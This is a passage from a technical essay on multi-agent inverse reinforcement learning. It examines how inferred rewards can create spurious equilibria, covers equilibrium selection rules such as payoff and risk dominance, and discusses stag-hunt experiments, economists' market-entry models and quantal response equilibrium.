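| $a_1,a_1$ (observed) | 3, 2 | 1 | 12, 11 | 2, 2 | 1 | 11, 11 |
| $a_1,a_2$ | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 | 1 | 8, 11 |
| $a_2,a_1$ | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 | 1 | 11, 8 |
| $a_2,a_2$ | 2, 3 | 1 | 11, 12 | −2, −2 | −1 | −11, −11 |

Under the inferred rewards, a player who deviates alone from the observed equilibrium still gets 11, so neither player gains by deviating and the rewards are feasible. But the two outcomes where the players choose different actions are now equilibria as well. At $a_1,a_2$, player 1 would fall from 8 to −11 by switching, and player 2 would stay at 11. The same holds at $a_2,a_1$ with the roles reversed. The outcome $a_2,a_2$ is an equilibrium of the true game but not under the inferred rewards.

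If a solver returns $a_1,a_2$, both players get a true reward of 0. Player 1 could get 11 by switching to reach $a_2,a_2$, and player 2 could get 11 by switching to reach $a_1,a_1$, so the true Nash gap is 11. At $a_2,a_1$, either player could get 12 by switching, so the gap is 12.

Freihaut and Ramponi give a lower bound of $1/(1-\gamma)=10$ because they count a loss of 1 at every step and ignore the larger first reward. The exact gaps are $1+1/(1-\gamma)=11$ and $2+1/(1-\gamma)=12$. If a solver picked one of the three pure equilibria at random, the average gap would be $(0+11+12)/3$, or about 7.7, rather than the 6.7 given by their bound.

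The ties also create mixed equilibria. If player 1 chooses $a_1$, player 2 is indifferent under the inferred rewards and may choose $a_2$ with any probability $q$. The true Nash gap is then $11q$, so a solver could return anything from the experts' behaviour to a complete failure to coordinate.

### The simulations

Freihaut and Ramponi also simulated this game. They computed an equilibrium of the true game, inferred rewards that made it feasible, and listed the equilibria of the inferred game that were not in the true one. They then picked an equilibrium of the inferred game at random, measured how much a player could gain by deviating from it in the true game, and averaged over 10,000 repetitions. They report that the inferred games had new equilibria that players could exploit. Their chart's scale ends at an average gap of 2, far below the gaps of 11 and 12 in the constructed example at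 $\gamma=0.9$.

The simulations support the claim that the failure can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it would. Freihaut and Ramponi describe the inference step only as "any IRL algorithm" that picks a feasible reward, and the result depends heavily on which one it picks. If the inferred later rewards depend only on the state, as in the table, mismatched outcomes can become pure equilibria in just two ways. Either the experts played a pure equilibrium and the inferred rewards contain an exact tie, or they played the mixed equilibrium and the inferred rewards reverse both players' preference for coordinating. Rewards drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never contain a tie, but a method that finds extreme solutions of linear inequalities could produce ties routinely.

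### Does every algorithm fail?

The formal statement, Proposition 3.4, is about "any" algorithm that chooses a non-constant feasible reward, but the proof gives only one such reward for one game. The proof therefore shows that such algorithms can fail, but does not show that all of them must.

A simple algorithm avoids the failure whenever the experts play a pure equilibrium. In each state, it gives each player a reward of 1 for taking the expert's action and 0 for any other. Following the expert is strictly better whatever the other players do, so the observed behaviour is the only equilibrium of the inferred game. Solving that game therefore recovers the behaviour with a Nash gap of zero. These rewards are feasible and not constant, so they contradict the literal wording of the proposition.

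These rewards are also useless for most purposes because they only encode the observed behaviour, as behaviour cloning does. Players optimising them would keep doing the same thing however much the environment changed. An algorithm can therefore pass the re-solving test in the original game without learning anything about what the players want.

The counterexample can still cause trouble when its ties are broken. Lowering the inferred first reward from 2 to 1.99 for the player who leaves the observed equilibrium breaks the ties and makes both choosing $a_1$ the only exact equilibrium. But the mismatched outcomes are still equilibria to within 0.01, so a solver that stops at an approximate answer could return one. Other failures involve no ties. Suppose the observer sees two suspects confess and infers the payoffs of the stag hunt, with Quiet in place of Stag and Confess in place of Hare.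 Both keeping quiet is then a new equilibrium, and each suspect strictly prefers to keep quiet if the other does. In the true game, each would gain 1 by confessing while the other kept quiet, or 10 if they played every day with $\gamma=0.9$.

The same pair of games gives a limit that does apply to every algorithm, once the environment changes. Suppose a machine that always hunts stag (or always keeps quiet) replaces player 2. Player 1's best response is Stag in the stag hunt and confessing in the prisoner's dilemma, and the other choice loses 1 in either game. The observed behaviour was identical in both games, so an algorithm given only that behaviour must make the same choice in both. Even if it randomises, it loses at least 1/2 on average in one of them, or 5 if the choice recurs every day.

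More recordings of the same equilibrium would not help. Freihaut and Ramponi do prove that an observer who can sample every state and joint action needs a number of samples of order

$$\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|S|\prod_i|A^i|}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

to learn the feasible set for a pure equilibrium to accuracy $\varepsilon$. Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A^i|$ is the number of player $i$'s actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. But accuracy in this theorem means that, for each inferred reward, *some* feasible reward exists under which re-solving works well. With perfect data, the inferred reward itself meets that requirement. By this standard the inferred rewards in the table contain no error, although they can cost the players 12.

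Barbara and colleagues' description of the result is more cautious than Proposition 3.4. They write that inferring rewards and then training new policies on them lacks guarantees without further restrictions, such as a unique equilibrium, and the counterexample establishes no more than this.

### Why single-player guarantees do not cover re-solving

Fu and colleagues proved that, in a normal-form game, if each player's inference satisfies utility matching, then policies learned from the inferred rewards are close to an equilibrium under the true rewards. The counterexample concerns a different calculation, so the two results are consistent.

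In Fu and colleagues' procedure, each player optimises its inferred reward while the others keep to their *observed* policies. When the game is solved again with the inferred rewards, all the players' policies can change together, and each player responds to the others' new policies. Utility matching constrains only the problem a player faces when the others behave as observed.

The rewards in Freihaut and Ramponi's table do not even satisfy utility matching. When player 2 chooses $a_1$, the inferred rewards make both $a_1$ and $a_2$ optimal for player 1, although under the true rewards $a_1$ earns 12 and $a_2$ earns 0. The two confessing suspects are a better test. If the observer infers the payoffs of the stag hunt, confessing is each suspect's only optimal response to a partner who confesses. Utility matching holds with no error, and Fu and colleagues' procedure correctly returns Confess–Confess.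 But a solver that looks for any equilibrium of the inferred game may return Quiet–Quiet, a case their theorem does not cover.

Their method often avoids this problem in practice, at least in a payoff table, because its inferred rewards do not depend on what the other players do. The action with the highest reward is therefore dominant, which protects the observed equilibrium in the same way as the copying reward.

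### Would it help to use every equilibrium?

Freihaut and Ramponi propose replacing the feasible set with a smaller one. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all Nash equilibria of the true game. Their Definition 3.5 accepts a reward only if, for every equilibrium $\pi$ in $\Pi$, every player, every state and every alternative policy, the values under that reward satisfy

$$V^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})>V^i(\tilde\pi^i,\pi^{-i}).$$

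The strict inequality is meant to exclude constant rewards, but it excludes too much. Read literally, it fails when the "alternative" is the equilibrium policy itself, since no value is greater than itself. Even if we exclude that case, it fails at every mixed equilibrium, because no reward can make a mixture of two actions better than both of them. The proposed set is therefore empty for the stag hunt and for the game in the counterexample, since both have a mixed equilibrium.

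Replacing $>$ with $\ge$ fixes this, and in the stag hunt the resulting set is informative. As before, the mixed equilibrium requires one of a hunter's two gains from matching the partner to be twice the other, and the pure equilibria now rule out negative gains. If the gains are positive for both hunters, the inferred game has the same equilibria as the true one. But the gains can also be zero, so the set again includes constant rewards, under which every behaviour is an equilibrium.

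The repaired set doesn't help with the prisoner's dilemma, because Confess–Confess is the only equilibrium and observing every equilibrium is the same as observing one. The stag hunt payoffs still qualify, even though they add an equilibrium at Quiet–Quiet. In this game they satisfy even the strict version, apart from the trivial comparison of a policy with itself. The definition ensures that every equilibrium of the true game is an equilibrium of the inferred game, but safe re-solving requires every equilibrium of the inferred game to be an equilibrium of the true one.

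Freihaut and Ramponi acknowledge that equilibria are hard to compute, but an observer who doesn't know the game's rewards cannot compute them at all. The observer would have to see every equilibrium played, and hunters who have settled on Hare–Hare have no reason to demonstrate Stag–Stag.

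## Which equilibrium should the experts be taken to have played?

An observer who has only seen Hare–Hare could add an assumption about how players choose among equilibria. For example, if hunters always settled on the equilibrium that is best for everyone, the observer could also infer something about the reward for stags from seeing them hunt hare. The problem of choosing among equilibria is called equilibrium selection, and it comes up at three points in multi-agent IRL.

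Equilibrium selection can matter at three stages. First, the observer has to identify which equilibrium produced the data. An observer who knows both hunters' policies can see which one they played, and needs a theory of selection only if the recordings are incomplete or come from several groups. Second, when inferring the rewards, the observer may require that the players would select the observed equilibrium under those rewards, which the Nash assumption alone does not require. Third, anyone who re-solves the game with the inferred rewards has to pick an equilibrium, even if those rewards are exactly right.

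An observer can use a selection rule for re-solving without using one for inference. A wrong rule for re-solving gives a wrong prediction, which later observations can correct, but a wrong rule for inference can remove the true rewards from the feasible set, and more recordings of the same behaviour will not restore them.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The best-known selection rules come from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if every player prefers it to all the other equilibria. In the stag hunt, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is Stag–Stag, where each hunter gets 4 instead of the 2 they would get at Hare–Hare.

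Risk dominance depends instead on what players lose by leaving an equilibrium alone. A hunter who abandons Stag–Stag gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. A hunter who abandons Hare–Hare gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2. In a two-by-two game, the rule multiplies the two players' losses and picks the pure equilibrium with the larger product:

$$\text{Stag–Stag: } 1\times1=1,\qquad \text{Hare–Hare: } 2\times2=4.$$

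Hare–Hare is therefore risk dominant. A hunter who has no idea what the partner will do, and so gives each action a probability of one half, expects a payoff of 2 from Stag and 2.5 from Hare.

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, use a finer measure, the size of stag's basin of attraction, which is the highest probability of the partner hunting hare at which stag is still a best response. In the hunters' game this size is 1/3, so stag is not risk dominant, which would require a size above 1/2.

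When the two criteria disagree, Harsanyi and Selten's theory generally gives priority to payoff dominance, so it predicts Stag–Stag here.

### How a selection rule changes the inferred rewards

Suppose an observer sees Hare–Hare, assumes payoff dominance and knows that the two hunters have the same payoffs. In the true game, Stag–Stag is an equilibrium that both hunters prefer, so the observer has to reject the true game. The observer must then wrongly conclude either that a shared stag is worth no more to the hunters than hunting hare side by side, or that each hunter would abandon a partner who went after the stag, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

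Risk dominance does better with this observation but fails with the other. In the table, $R(S,H)$ is a hunter's payoff from hunting stag while the partner hunts hare. The payoff-dominance conditions apply only if the unobserved pure outcome is also an equilibrium.

| Observed | Rule | Extra condition on the rewards | With the true payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare–Hare | Payoff dominance | $R(H,H)\ge R(S,S)$ | $2\ge4$, false |
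| Hare–Hare | Risk dominance | $R(H,H)-R(S,H)\ge R(S,S)-R(H,S)$ | $2\ge1$, true |
| Stag–Stag | Payoff dominance | $R(S,S)\ge R(H,H)$ | $4\ge2$, true |
| Stag–Stag | Risk dominance | $R(S,S)-R(H,S)\ge R(H,H)-R(S,H)$ | $1\ge2$, false |

Each rule is attractive because it gives the observer information about payoffs that the observed behaviour does not determine, but this information comes entirely from the rule.

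Payoff dominance also depends on the part of each hunter's payoff that is set by the partner's action alone, which the hunters' choices could never reveal. Suppose each hunter gets a bonus of 3 whenever the *partner* hunts hare. Hare–Hare is now worth 5 and Stag–Stag is still worth 4, so the payoff-dominant equilibrium has changed. No hunter's best response has changed, because a hunter's own action doesn't affect whether they get the bonus. Even an observer who knew how each hunter would respond to every possible partner strategy could not tell the two games apart. Risk dominance doesn't have this problem, because the bonus cancels out of the losses from deviating.

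### What people do in the laboratory

The classic experiment is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes its design and offers an explanation of the results.

Groups of 14 to 16 students played a stag hunt with seven options. Each student privately chose an effort $e$ from 1 to 7, and the lowest effort in the group, $m$, determined how much the group produced. A student's payment in dollars was

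$$0.60+0.20\,m-0.10\,e.$$

If everyone chooses 7, each student gets \$1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each gets \$0.70. It is an equilibrium for all students to choose the same effort, whatever the level, because a student who raises their effort alone pays 10 cents per level and gains nothing, while one who lowers it alone saves 10 cents per level but loses 20. The same students also played a version in which effort was free (without the $0.10\,e$ term), and they played in small groups, nearly all of them pairs.

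| Group | Cost of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 students | 10 cents a level | 72% at the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| 14–16 students | Free | 84% at the highest effort at once, 96% by the fifth round |
| 14–16 students | 10 cents a level again | 84% at the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Pairs, same partner | 10 cents a level | 90% at the highest effort within seven rounds |
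| Pairs, new partner each round | 10 cents a level | No clear trend |

The students evidently understood the game, because they chose the highest effort when it carried no risk. Large groups failed because one cautious member can spoil the outcome. Suppose each of 15 other students chooses 7 with probability 0.95 and otherwise chooses 1. All of them choose 7 with probability $0.95^{15}$, or about 46%, so effort 7 has an expected payoff of about 66 cents, while effort 1 guarantees 70 cents. With one equally reliable partner, the expected payoff of effort 7 is \$1.24.

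An observer who assumed payoff dominance would infer from the large groups' choices that the students valued everyone choosing 7 no more than everyone choosing 1, when it was worth nearly twice as much to them. The pairs, paid by the same formula, mostly reached the equilibrium in which both students chose 7. Repetition may explain part of this, since Crawford notes that students who kept the same partner seemed to choose partly to influence that partner's later choices.

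In another version, payments depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum. Groups of nine almost always settled on the equilibrium that matched the median of their own first round. These medians differed between groups, and since every group faced the same payoffs, only their history can explain why they settled on different equilibria.

Results from the two-action stag hunt are similarly mixed. Dal Bó and colleagues combined eight earlier experiments with 970 subjects and 18 sets of payoffs. Subjects chose stag more often when it was risk dominant, and more often still as its basin of attraction grew. But neither dominance criterion predicted behaviour reliably. With one set of payoffs, stag had a basin of exactly 1/3, as in the hunters' game. Hare was therefore risk dominant, but nine of the ten subjects chose stag in the eighth round. In eight sessions with a basin of 1/4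 and equivalent payoffs, the share choosing stag in that round ranged from none to all. Some of the variation may come from differences in design, such as how often subjects met the same partner. Subjects in a new experiment, who played sixteen stag hunts at once, chose stag less often at intermediate basin sizes than subjects in the earlier experiments.

Since people with the same payoffs reach different equilibria, no rule based on payoffs alone can always be right. An observer could still treat such a rule as probabilistic. Suppose they consider the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma equally likely, and believe that pairs in a stag hunt reach Stag–Stag 70% of the time and Hare–Hare 30% of the time. After seeing the equivalent of Hare–Hare, they should give the stag hunt a probability of $0.3/(0.3+1)$, or about 23%, which makes the true game less likely than before but does not rule it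 out.

### Five assumptions with selection built in

Lin, Adams and Beling present five methods for two-player games. Each method assumes a standard of behaviour that, they argue, at most one outcome can meet, so choosing the standard also determines which equilibrium the players are assumed to play.

| Assumption | Requirement | Outcome in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | Highest total payoff of any joint behaviour | Stag–Stag |
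| Coordination equilibrium | Nash equilibrium where each player gets its highest possible payoff | Stag–Stag |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | Highest total payoff of any Nash equilibrium | Stag–Stag |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | The same, but players may also follow a shared signal | Stag–Stag |
| Adversarial equilibrium | Nash equilibrium where neither player is hurt if the other changes action | Hare–Hare |

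Hare–Hare is adversarial because a hare hunter whose partner switches to stag gets 3 instead of 2. At Stag–Stag, a partner's switch to hare would reduce the other hunter's payoff by 4.

Three of the assumptions translate exactly into linear inequalities. In the notation used earlier for the Nash condition, let $B_a$ be the table of averages when the players take the joint action $a$ for certain. Observed policies $\pi$ are a cooperative strategy exactly when

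$$(B_\pi-B_a)\,D_\pi(R^1+R^2)\succeq0\quad\text{for every joint action } a.$$

For a coordination equilibrium, the same inequality has to hold for $R^1$ and $R^2$ separately. For an adversarial equilibrium, the observer adds to the Nash inequalities the condition that player $i$ does not lose when the other player, $j$, switches to any action $a^j$:

$$(B_{\pi|a^j}-B_\pi)\,D_\pi R^i\succeq0.$$

The method then picks the rewards closest to a prior guess, as in the soccer studies.

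The utilitarian assumptions are harder to express. To check that an equilibrium has the highest total, an observer would have to know the game's other equilibria, and these depend on the unknown rewards. Lin, Adams and Beling therefore use an indirect criterion. Let $V(s)$ be the players' total value under the observed policies, and let $y(s)$ be the highest total they could reach by choosing the best joint action once and then returning to those policies. Subject to the equilibrium inequalities, the method looks for rewards that maximise

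$$\sum_s\big[V(s)-w\,(y(s)-V(s))\big],$$

usually with a penalty for having many non-zero rewards. The weight $w$ is positive, so the method favours rewards under which the observed behaviour has a high total and leaves little room for joint improvement.

This criterion can fail even when the assumption behind it is true. The assumption holds in the prisoner's dilemma, because Confess–Confess is the only equilibrium and so has the highest total. Under the true payoffs, $V=2$ and $y=6$, so the score is $2-4w$. If each suspect instead gets 4 when both confess and 0 otherwise, the score is 8, and the rewards also have fewer non-zero entries. The method would therefore select a game with no dilemma. The theorem offered in support of the criterion covers only comparisons between equilibria of one game, not the method's comparison between rewards for one observed behaviour.

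As the paper states, the utilitarian rules do not always pick a single equilibrium either. In Chicken, each pure equilibrium gives one driver 1 and the other −1, for a total of 0. The mixed equilibrium has a lower total, so the two pure ones tie for the highest.

The methods were accurate in simulations. In the first of two grid games, which had 72 states, each of two players tried to reach its own goal square. The researchers computed behaviour that met one of the assumptions, then inferred the rewards with the matching method and with two older ones. One older method was single-agent IRL, and the other assumed only a Nash equilibrium and maximised the gap between the observed action and the alternatives. The table gives the error in the inferred rewards after rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1.

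| How the players behaved | Matching method | Single-agent IRL | Nash only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | 0.0015 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 0.026 | 0.409 | 0.085 |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | 0.0013 | 0.287 | 0.089 |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.271 | 0.104 |

In the last row, the players were at a Nash equilibrium, so the Nash-only method made no false assumption about them. Its error came from how it chose among feasible rewards. Lin, Adams and Beling suggest that their own methods did so well partly because they had strong prior information, carefully tuned weights and behaviour that exactly matched the assumed equilibrium. When they replaced the policies in ten of the 72 states with random play, the error of the utilitarian Nash method rose from 0 to 0.116. They did not test, for example, the utilitarian method on players stuck at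 a worse equilibrium, as in the large effort groups.

They tested the adversarial method on soccer without building in the assumption that one player's gain was the other's loss. When the ball changed hands in 40% of collisions, a player using rewards inferred with an intermediate guess and linked rewards won 24.9% of rounds and lost 24.9% against an opponent who knew the true rewards. With a weak guess and independent rewards, the player won none and lost 32.4%.

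### Assuming that there is nothing to select

Some methods avoid having to choose an equilibrium by assuming that only one qualifies. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) makes this assumption to derive MA-GAIL, which Fu and colleagues used as a comparison in Keep-Away.

The derivation extends a single-agent argument. One agent may have many optimal policies, but blending two of them gives another optimal policy, and exactly one optimal policy has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most random. Assuming that the expert follows this policy therefore gives a single prediction. Song and colleagues similarly define the solution of a game as the Nash equilibrium with the highest entropy. But a blend of two equilibria need not be an equilibrium, so this argument does not show that the solution is unique. Their main theorem assumes that every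 inferred reward has a unique solution.

Even when the rule selects a single equilibrium, it may be the wrong one. In the stag hunt, the rule selects the mixed equilibrium because it is the only one with any randomness. Hunters who had settled on Stag–Stag or Hare–Hare would contradict that prediction every day.

The MA-GAIL algorithm departs from the theory. It drops the entropy terms and trains each learner to fool its own classifier. It copies whichever equilibrium the recordings show, so it never has to compute one for an inferred game. When agents had to carry a plank over rougher ground than the experts had faced, a version of MA-GAIL failed 26.2% of the time, compared with 39.8% for cloned agents. But MA-GAIL does not recover the experts' rewards. As *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out, its classifiers can no longer distinguish learner from expert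 once it is perfectly trained, so their output contains no information about those rewards.

Copying also requires that all the recordings show the same equilibrium. Song and colleagues assume that a single joint policy generated the recordings, which was true in their experiments because they had programmed or trained the experts themselves.

### Recordings from different groups

Suppose instead that an observer collects one day's hunting from each of many pairs, and that half the pairs always hunt stag while the other half always hunt hare. As before, cloning each hunter's average behaviour would not reproduce an equilibrium. Rewards inferred from the averages would also be wrong.

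If the observer reads them as independent mixed strategies, both actions must be equally good against a partner who hunts stag half the time. This requires

$$R(S,S)-R(H,S)=R(H,H)-R(S,H).$$

The true values are 1 and 2, so the observer has ruled out the true game, even though every pair in the data was at one of its equilibria.

More generally, if a share $p$ of the pairs hunt stag, the observer concludes that a hunter's gain from matching a stag-hunting partner is $(1-p)/p$ times the gain from matching a hare-hunting one. This ratio falls as $p$ rises, so stag hunting appears less valuable when more pairs choose it. If 90% of pairs hunt stag, the ratio is 1/9. The ratio is correct only if $p$ is 2/3, the probability of hunting stag in the true mixed equilibrium.

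The observer can detect the mistake by recording each pair's actions jointly. Two hunters who independently chose stag with probability one half would mismatch on half of all days, but these pairs never do. They may match because different pairs play different equilibria, or because the hunters follow a common signal. Watching the same pair for several days would help to distinguish these explanations. In a one-shot stag hunt, MA-GAIL's separate classifiers would miss the pattern because each receives only one hunter's action. They could not distinguish the experts from two learners who choose by independent coin tosses.

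### How economists deal with several equilibria

Economists have faced the same problem since at least the 1980s, when they began to infer firms' profits from their decisions to enter a market. Suppose two similar shops each decide whether to open in a town. A shop earns revenue of 3 if it opens alone and 1 if both open. It also pays a cost to open, which is spread evenly between 0 and 4 across towns.

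| Cost in the town | Share of towns | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 25% | Both open |
| Between 1 and 3 | 50% | Only A opens, or only B opens |
| Above 3 | 25% | Neither opens |

In half the towns, the model does not predict *which* shop opens, only that exactly one will. This is why Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss, in papers published in 1990 and 1991, based their estimates on the number of firms. Suppose an economist knows the distribution of costs but not the takings. Since 25% of towns have two shops, the economist can work out that a shop sharing a town takes 1, and since 25% have none, that a shop alone in a town takes 3. This requires no rule for selecting an equilibrium, as long as the shops do not randomise.

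Counting works here because the players want to act differently from each other, as in Chicken, so the pure equilibria differ only in who does what. It would not work in the stag hunt, where two players hunt stag in one pure equilibrium and none do in the other.

Elie Tamer showed in 2003 how to use the rest of the data without a selection rule. The model limits the probability that only A opens but does not determine it. That probability must be at least the share of towns where this is the only equilibrium (here none) and at most the share where it is an equilibrium (here 50%). Economists then keep all the payoffs whose limits are consistent with the data. Tamer also showed when the limits determine the payoffs exactly. They can do so, for example, when something affects only A's profit and makes A practically certain to open in some towns, because B then faces an ordinary decision problem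 there.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on how many pairs of hunters place a high value on a shared stag. Suppose pairs differ in that value, while the other payoffs are those in the table. Stag–Stag is an equilibrium only for pairs who value a shared stag at 3 or more, so if 60% of pairs hunt stag, at least 60% must value it that highly. The other 40% might also do so but be stuck at Hare–Hare. The data are therefore consistent with any share from 60% to 100%, just as the feasible reward set includes every reward consistent with the observed behaviour.

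For games played over time, economists often assume instead that all the markets in the data with the same observable characteristics are in the same equilibrium. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira, and separately Patrick Bajari, Lanier Benkard and Jonathan Levin, developed methods based on this assumption in 2007. These methods work much like the one-player-at-a-time method of Fu and colleagues, and they estimate every firm's policy from the pooled data. The economist doesn't have to know which equilibrium the firms are in or why they are in it.

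For IRL this is a much weaker assumption than payoff dominance. A long record of one group satisfies it automatically if the group never switches equilibrium. Data from many groups may not satisfy it. In the median-effort experiment, for example, groups with identical payoffs settled at different levels. The assumption also does not help with re-solving, because knowing that all the firms were in one equilibrium is not enough to predict which one they would reach under new conditions.

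### Which equilibrium do learning algorithms reach?

When the experts are artificial agents, an observer may know how they learned, which can be better evidence than a general principle. Suppose two hunters start with probabilities $p$ and $q$ of hunting stag and adjust them in small steps, each in the direction that increases its own payoff. This is the simplest form of policy-gradient learning. Hunter 1's payoff rises with $p$ at the rate $3q-2$, and hunter 2's rises with $q$ at the rate $3p-2$, so the sum of the probabilities changes at the rate

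$$3(p+q)-4.$$

If the sum starts above 4/3, it keeps growing and the hunters reach Stag–Stag, while a lower start leads them to Hare–Hare. When starting points are drawn at random, only 2/9 of pairs, or about 22%, learn to hunt stag.

Changing the learning rule can change how often agents reach a given equilibrium. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) ran a stag hunt from 441 starting points. Ordinary policy-gradient learners reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27.0% of them, while learners that also considered how their actions would affect their partner's learning reached it from 42.6%. The gain did not come from considering only their own future learning. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the share of successful runs rose from 8% to between 32% and 37%.

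Comparisons of models of human learning support the same conclusion. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* compares players who respond to their beliefs about what others will do with players who learn culturally from one another. Cultural learning reaches an efficient equilibrium from far more starting points. As the stakes grow without limit, it always reaches one, while belief-based learning never does.

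Most pairs of simple learners would end up at Hare–Hare even if they valued a stag, so an observer who sees two trained agents there has little reason to conclude that they don't value one.

The same results show that re-solving the game is risky, because two researchers with identical inferred rewards could predict different behaviour if they used different algorithms. Starting the algorithm from the observed policies is one sensible precaution. Shcherbinin and colleagues build on an earlier proof that policy-gradient learners who start close enough to a stable equilibrium converge to it. If the game has changed only slightly, starting there favours the equilibrium nearest to what the experts did. It helps less when the inferred rewards have exact ties, as in Freihaut and Ramponi's counterexample, because an indifferent player has no reason to return to the observed action. After a large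 change, the old behaviour may also lie in another equilibrium's basin of attraction.

A designer who controls the new players can also build a rule for selecting an equilibrium into them. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this for teams of language models in *DICE*. They argue that such teams are often unreliable because several ways of working together, such as dividing up a task or debating it, are each self-consistent, and small changes in the prompts can switch the team from one to another. *DICE* rewards each model for keeping some randomness in its choices. If this reward is strong enough compared with the models' influence on one another, the game has only one equilibrium, and learning converges to it. On reasoning and planning tasks, the prompt-only version improved on comparable methods by an average of 4.3 percentage points, and the fine-tuned version by 8.5. Xie and colleagues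 acknowledge that the condition for a single equilibrium can be too strict for large language models, and they use it mainly as a guide to design.

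## Does assuming noisy players remove the ambiguity?

Xie and colleagues gave their agents a reason to randomise so that the game would have a single equilibrium. An observer can similarly assume that the experts choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. If a game between such players has only one equilibrium, the observer does not have to select among several. Noisy players also try every action occasionally, so their behaviour provides evidence about actions that players at a pure Nash equilibrium never take.

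Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the standard model of noisy players, the quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in 1995. In its usual form, player $i$ chooses action $a^i$ with probability

$$\pi^i(a^i)=\frac{\exp(\bar Q^i(a^i)/\lambda)}{\sum_{b^i}\exp(\bar Q^i(b^i)/\lambda)}.$$

Here $\bar Q^i(a^i)$ is the action's expected value to the player against the others' policies, and $\lambda > 0$ is the noise level. This rule is called softmax. If one action has an expected value $\lambda$ higher than another's, the player chooses it about 2.7 times as often. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the player nearly always picks a best response, and when $\lambda$ is very large, the player chooses almost uniformly at random. A QRE is a set of independent policies, one per player, in which every player responds to the others according to this rule.

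McKelvey and Palfrey considered players who misjudge their payoffs by random amounts. Entropy regularisation leads to the same formula without assuming that players make mistakes. It gives each player a bonus for being unpredictable, equal to $\lambda$ times the entropy of its policy. Suppose a player has two actions, the first pays $d$ more than the second, and the player chooses the first with probability $x$. As $x$ increases, the expected payoff changes at the rate $d$ and the bonus at the rate $-\lambda\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. The total is largest when these rates sum to zero, so $d=\lambda\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which is the softmax rule. In a Markov game the players collect this bonus at every step, so $\bar Q^i$ includes future bonuses as well as future rewards.

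A QRE is usually not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because the players sometimes choose inferior actions. In a one-shot game, though, the bonus for a player with $k$ actions is at most $\lambda\ln k$, so that player can gain at most this much by deviating.

### One noisy equilibrium or three?

The stag hunt is a simple test of uniqueness. Recall that Stag is worth $3x-2$ more than Hare when the partner hunts stag with probability $x$. In a QRE where both hunters have the same noise level, they must also have the same probability of hunting stag. (The more often a partner hunts stag, the more often a hunter does. If hunter 1 hunted stag more often than hunter 2, hunter 2 would be responding to the keener partner and so would hunt stag more often than hunter 1, a contradiction.) The equilibria are therefore the solutions of

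$$x=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(3x-2)/\lambda)}.$$

| Noise level $\lambda$ | Probability that each hunter plays Stag | Average payoff to each hunter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.765 | 2.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.976 | 3.88 |

At a noise level of 1 there is a single equilibrium. At 0.25 there are three, which are noisy versions of Hare–Hare, the mixed equilibrium and Stag–Stag, and their values differ almost as much as before. The change happens at about 0.32, where a hunter who is certain that the partner will hunt stag still hunts hare 4% of the time.

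The noise has to be large relative to the possible loss for the QRE to be unique. In the four-state game that Freihaut and Ramponi used as their counterexample, an early failure to coordinate lowers the players' return by up to 12 when $\gamma=0.9$. That game has a single QRE only if the noise level $\lambda$ is at least about 5.7. A player with that much noise would choose the wrong action 11% of the time even if certain of the partner's choice. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, both the possible loss and the noise needed grow without limit.

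Freihaut and Ramponi nevertheless write that entropy regularisation reduces the equilibria to a unique one, "eliminating the selection problem". They cite *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, in which Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021) prove that every game has at least one QRE, but prove uniqueness only for weighted zero-sum polymatrix games. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a two-player game with each of its neighbours in a network, uses the same action in all of them and adds up the payoffs. The game is weighted zero-sum if some set of positive weights, one per player, makes the weighted sum of everyone's payoffs zero whatever they do. The stag hunt is outside this class because both hunters prefer Stag–Stag to Hare–Hare, so no positive weights can make the sum zero at both outcomes.

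The proof shows why competition matters. Leonardos and colleagues consider players who continually shift probability towards actions that have earned high payoffs, while keeping some randomness. They measure how far current play is from any QRE $p$ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. In a weighted zero-sum game, the effects of the payoffs on this distance cancel out, and the randomness makes it shrink steadily. There can't be a second QRE, because players who started there would stay put, yet their distance from $p$ would have to shrink. In the stag hunt, the effects of the payoffs don't cancel out. When both hunters go after stags more often than at $p$, each makes stag hunting more attractive to the other, which pushes them further from $p$.

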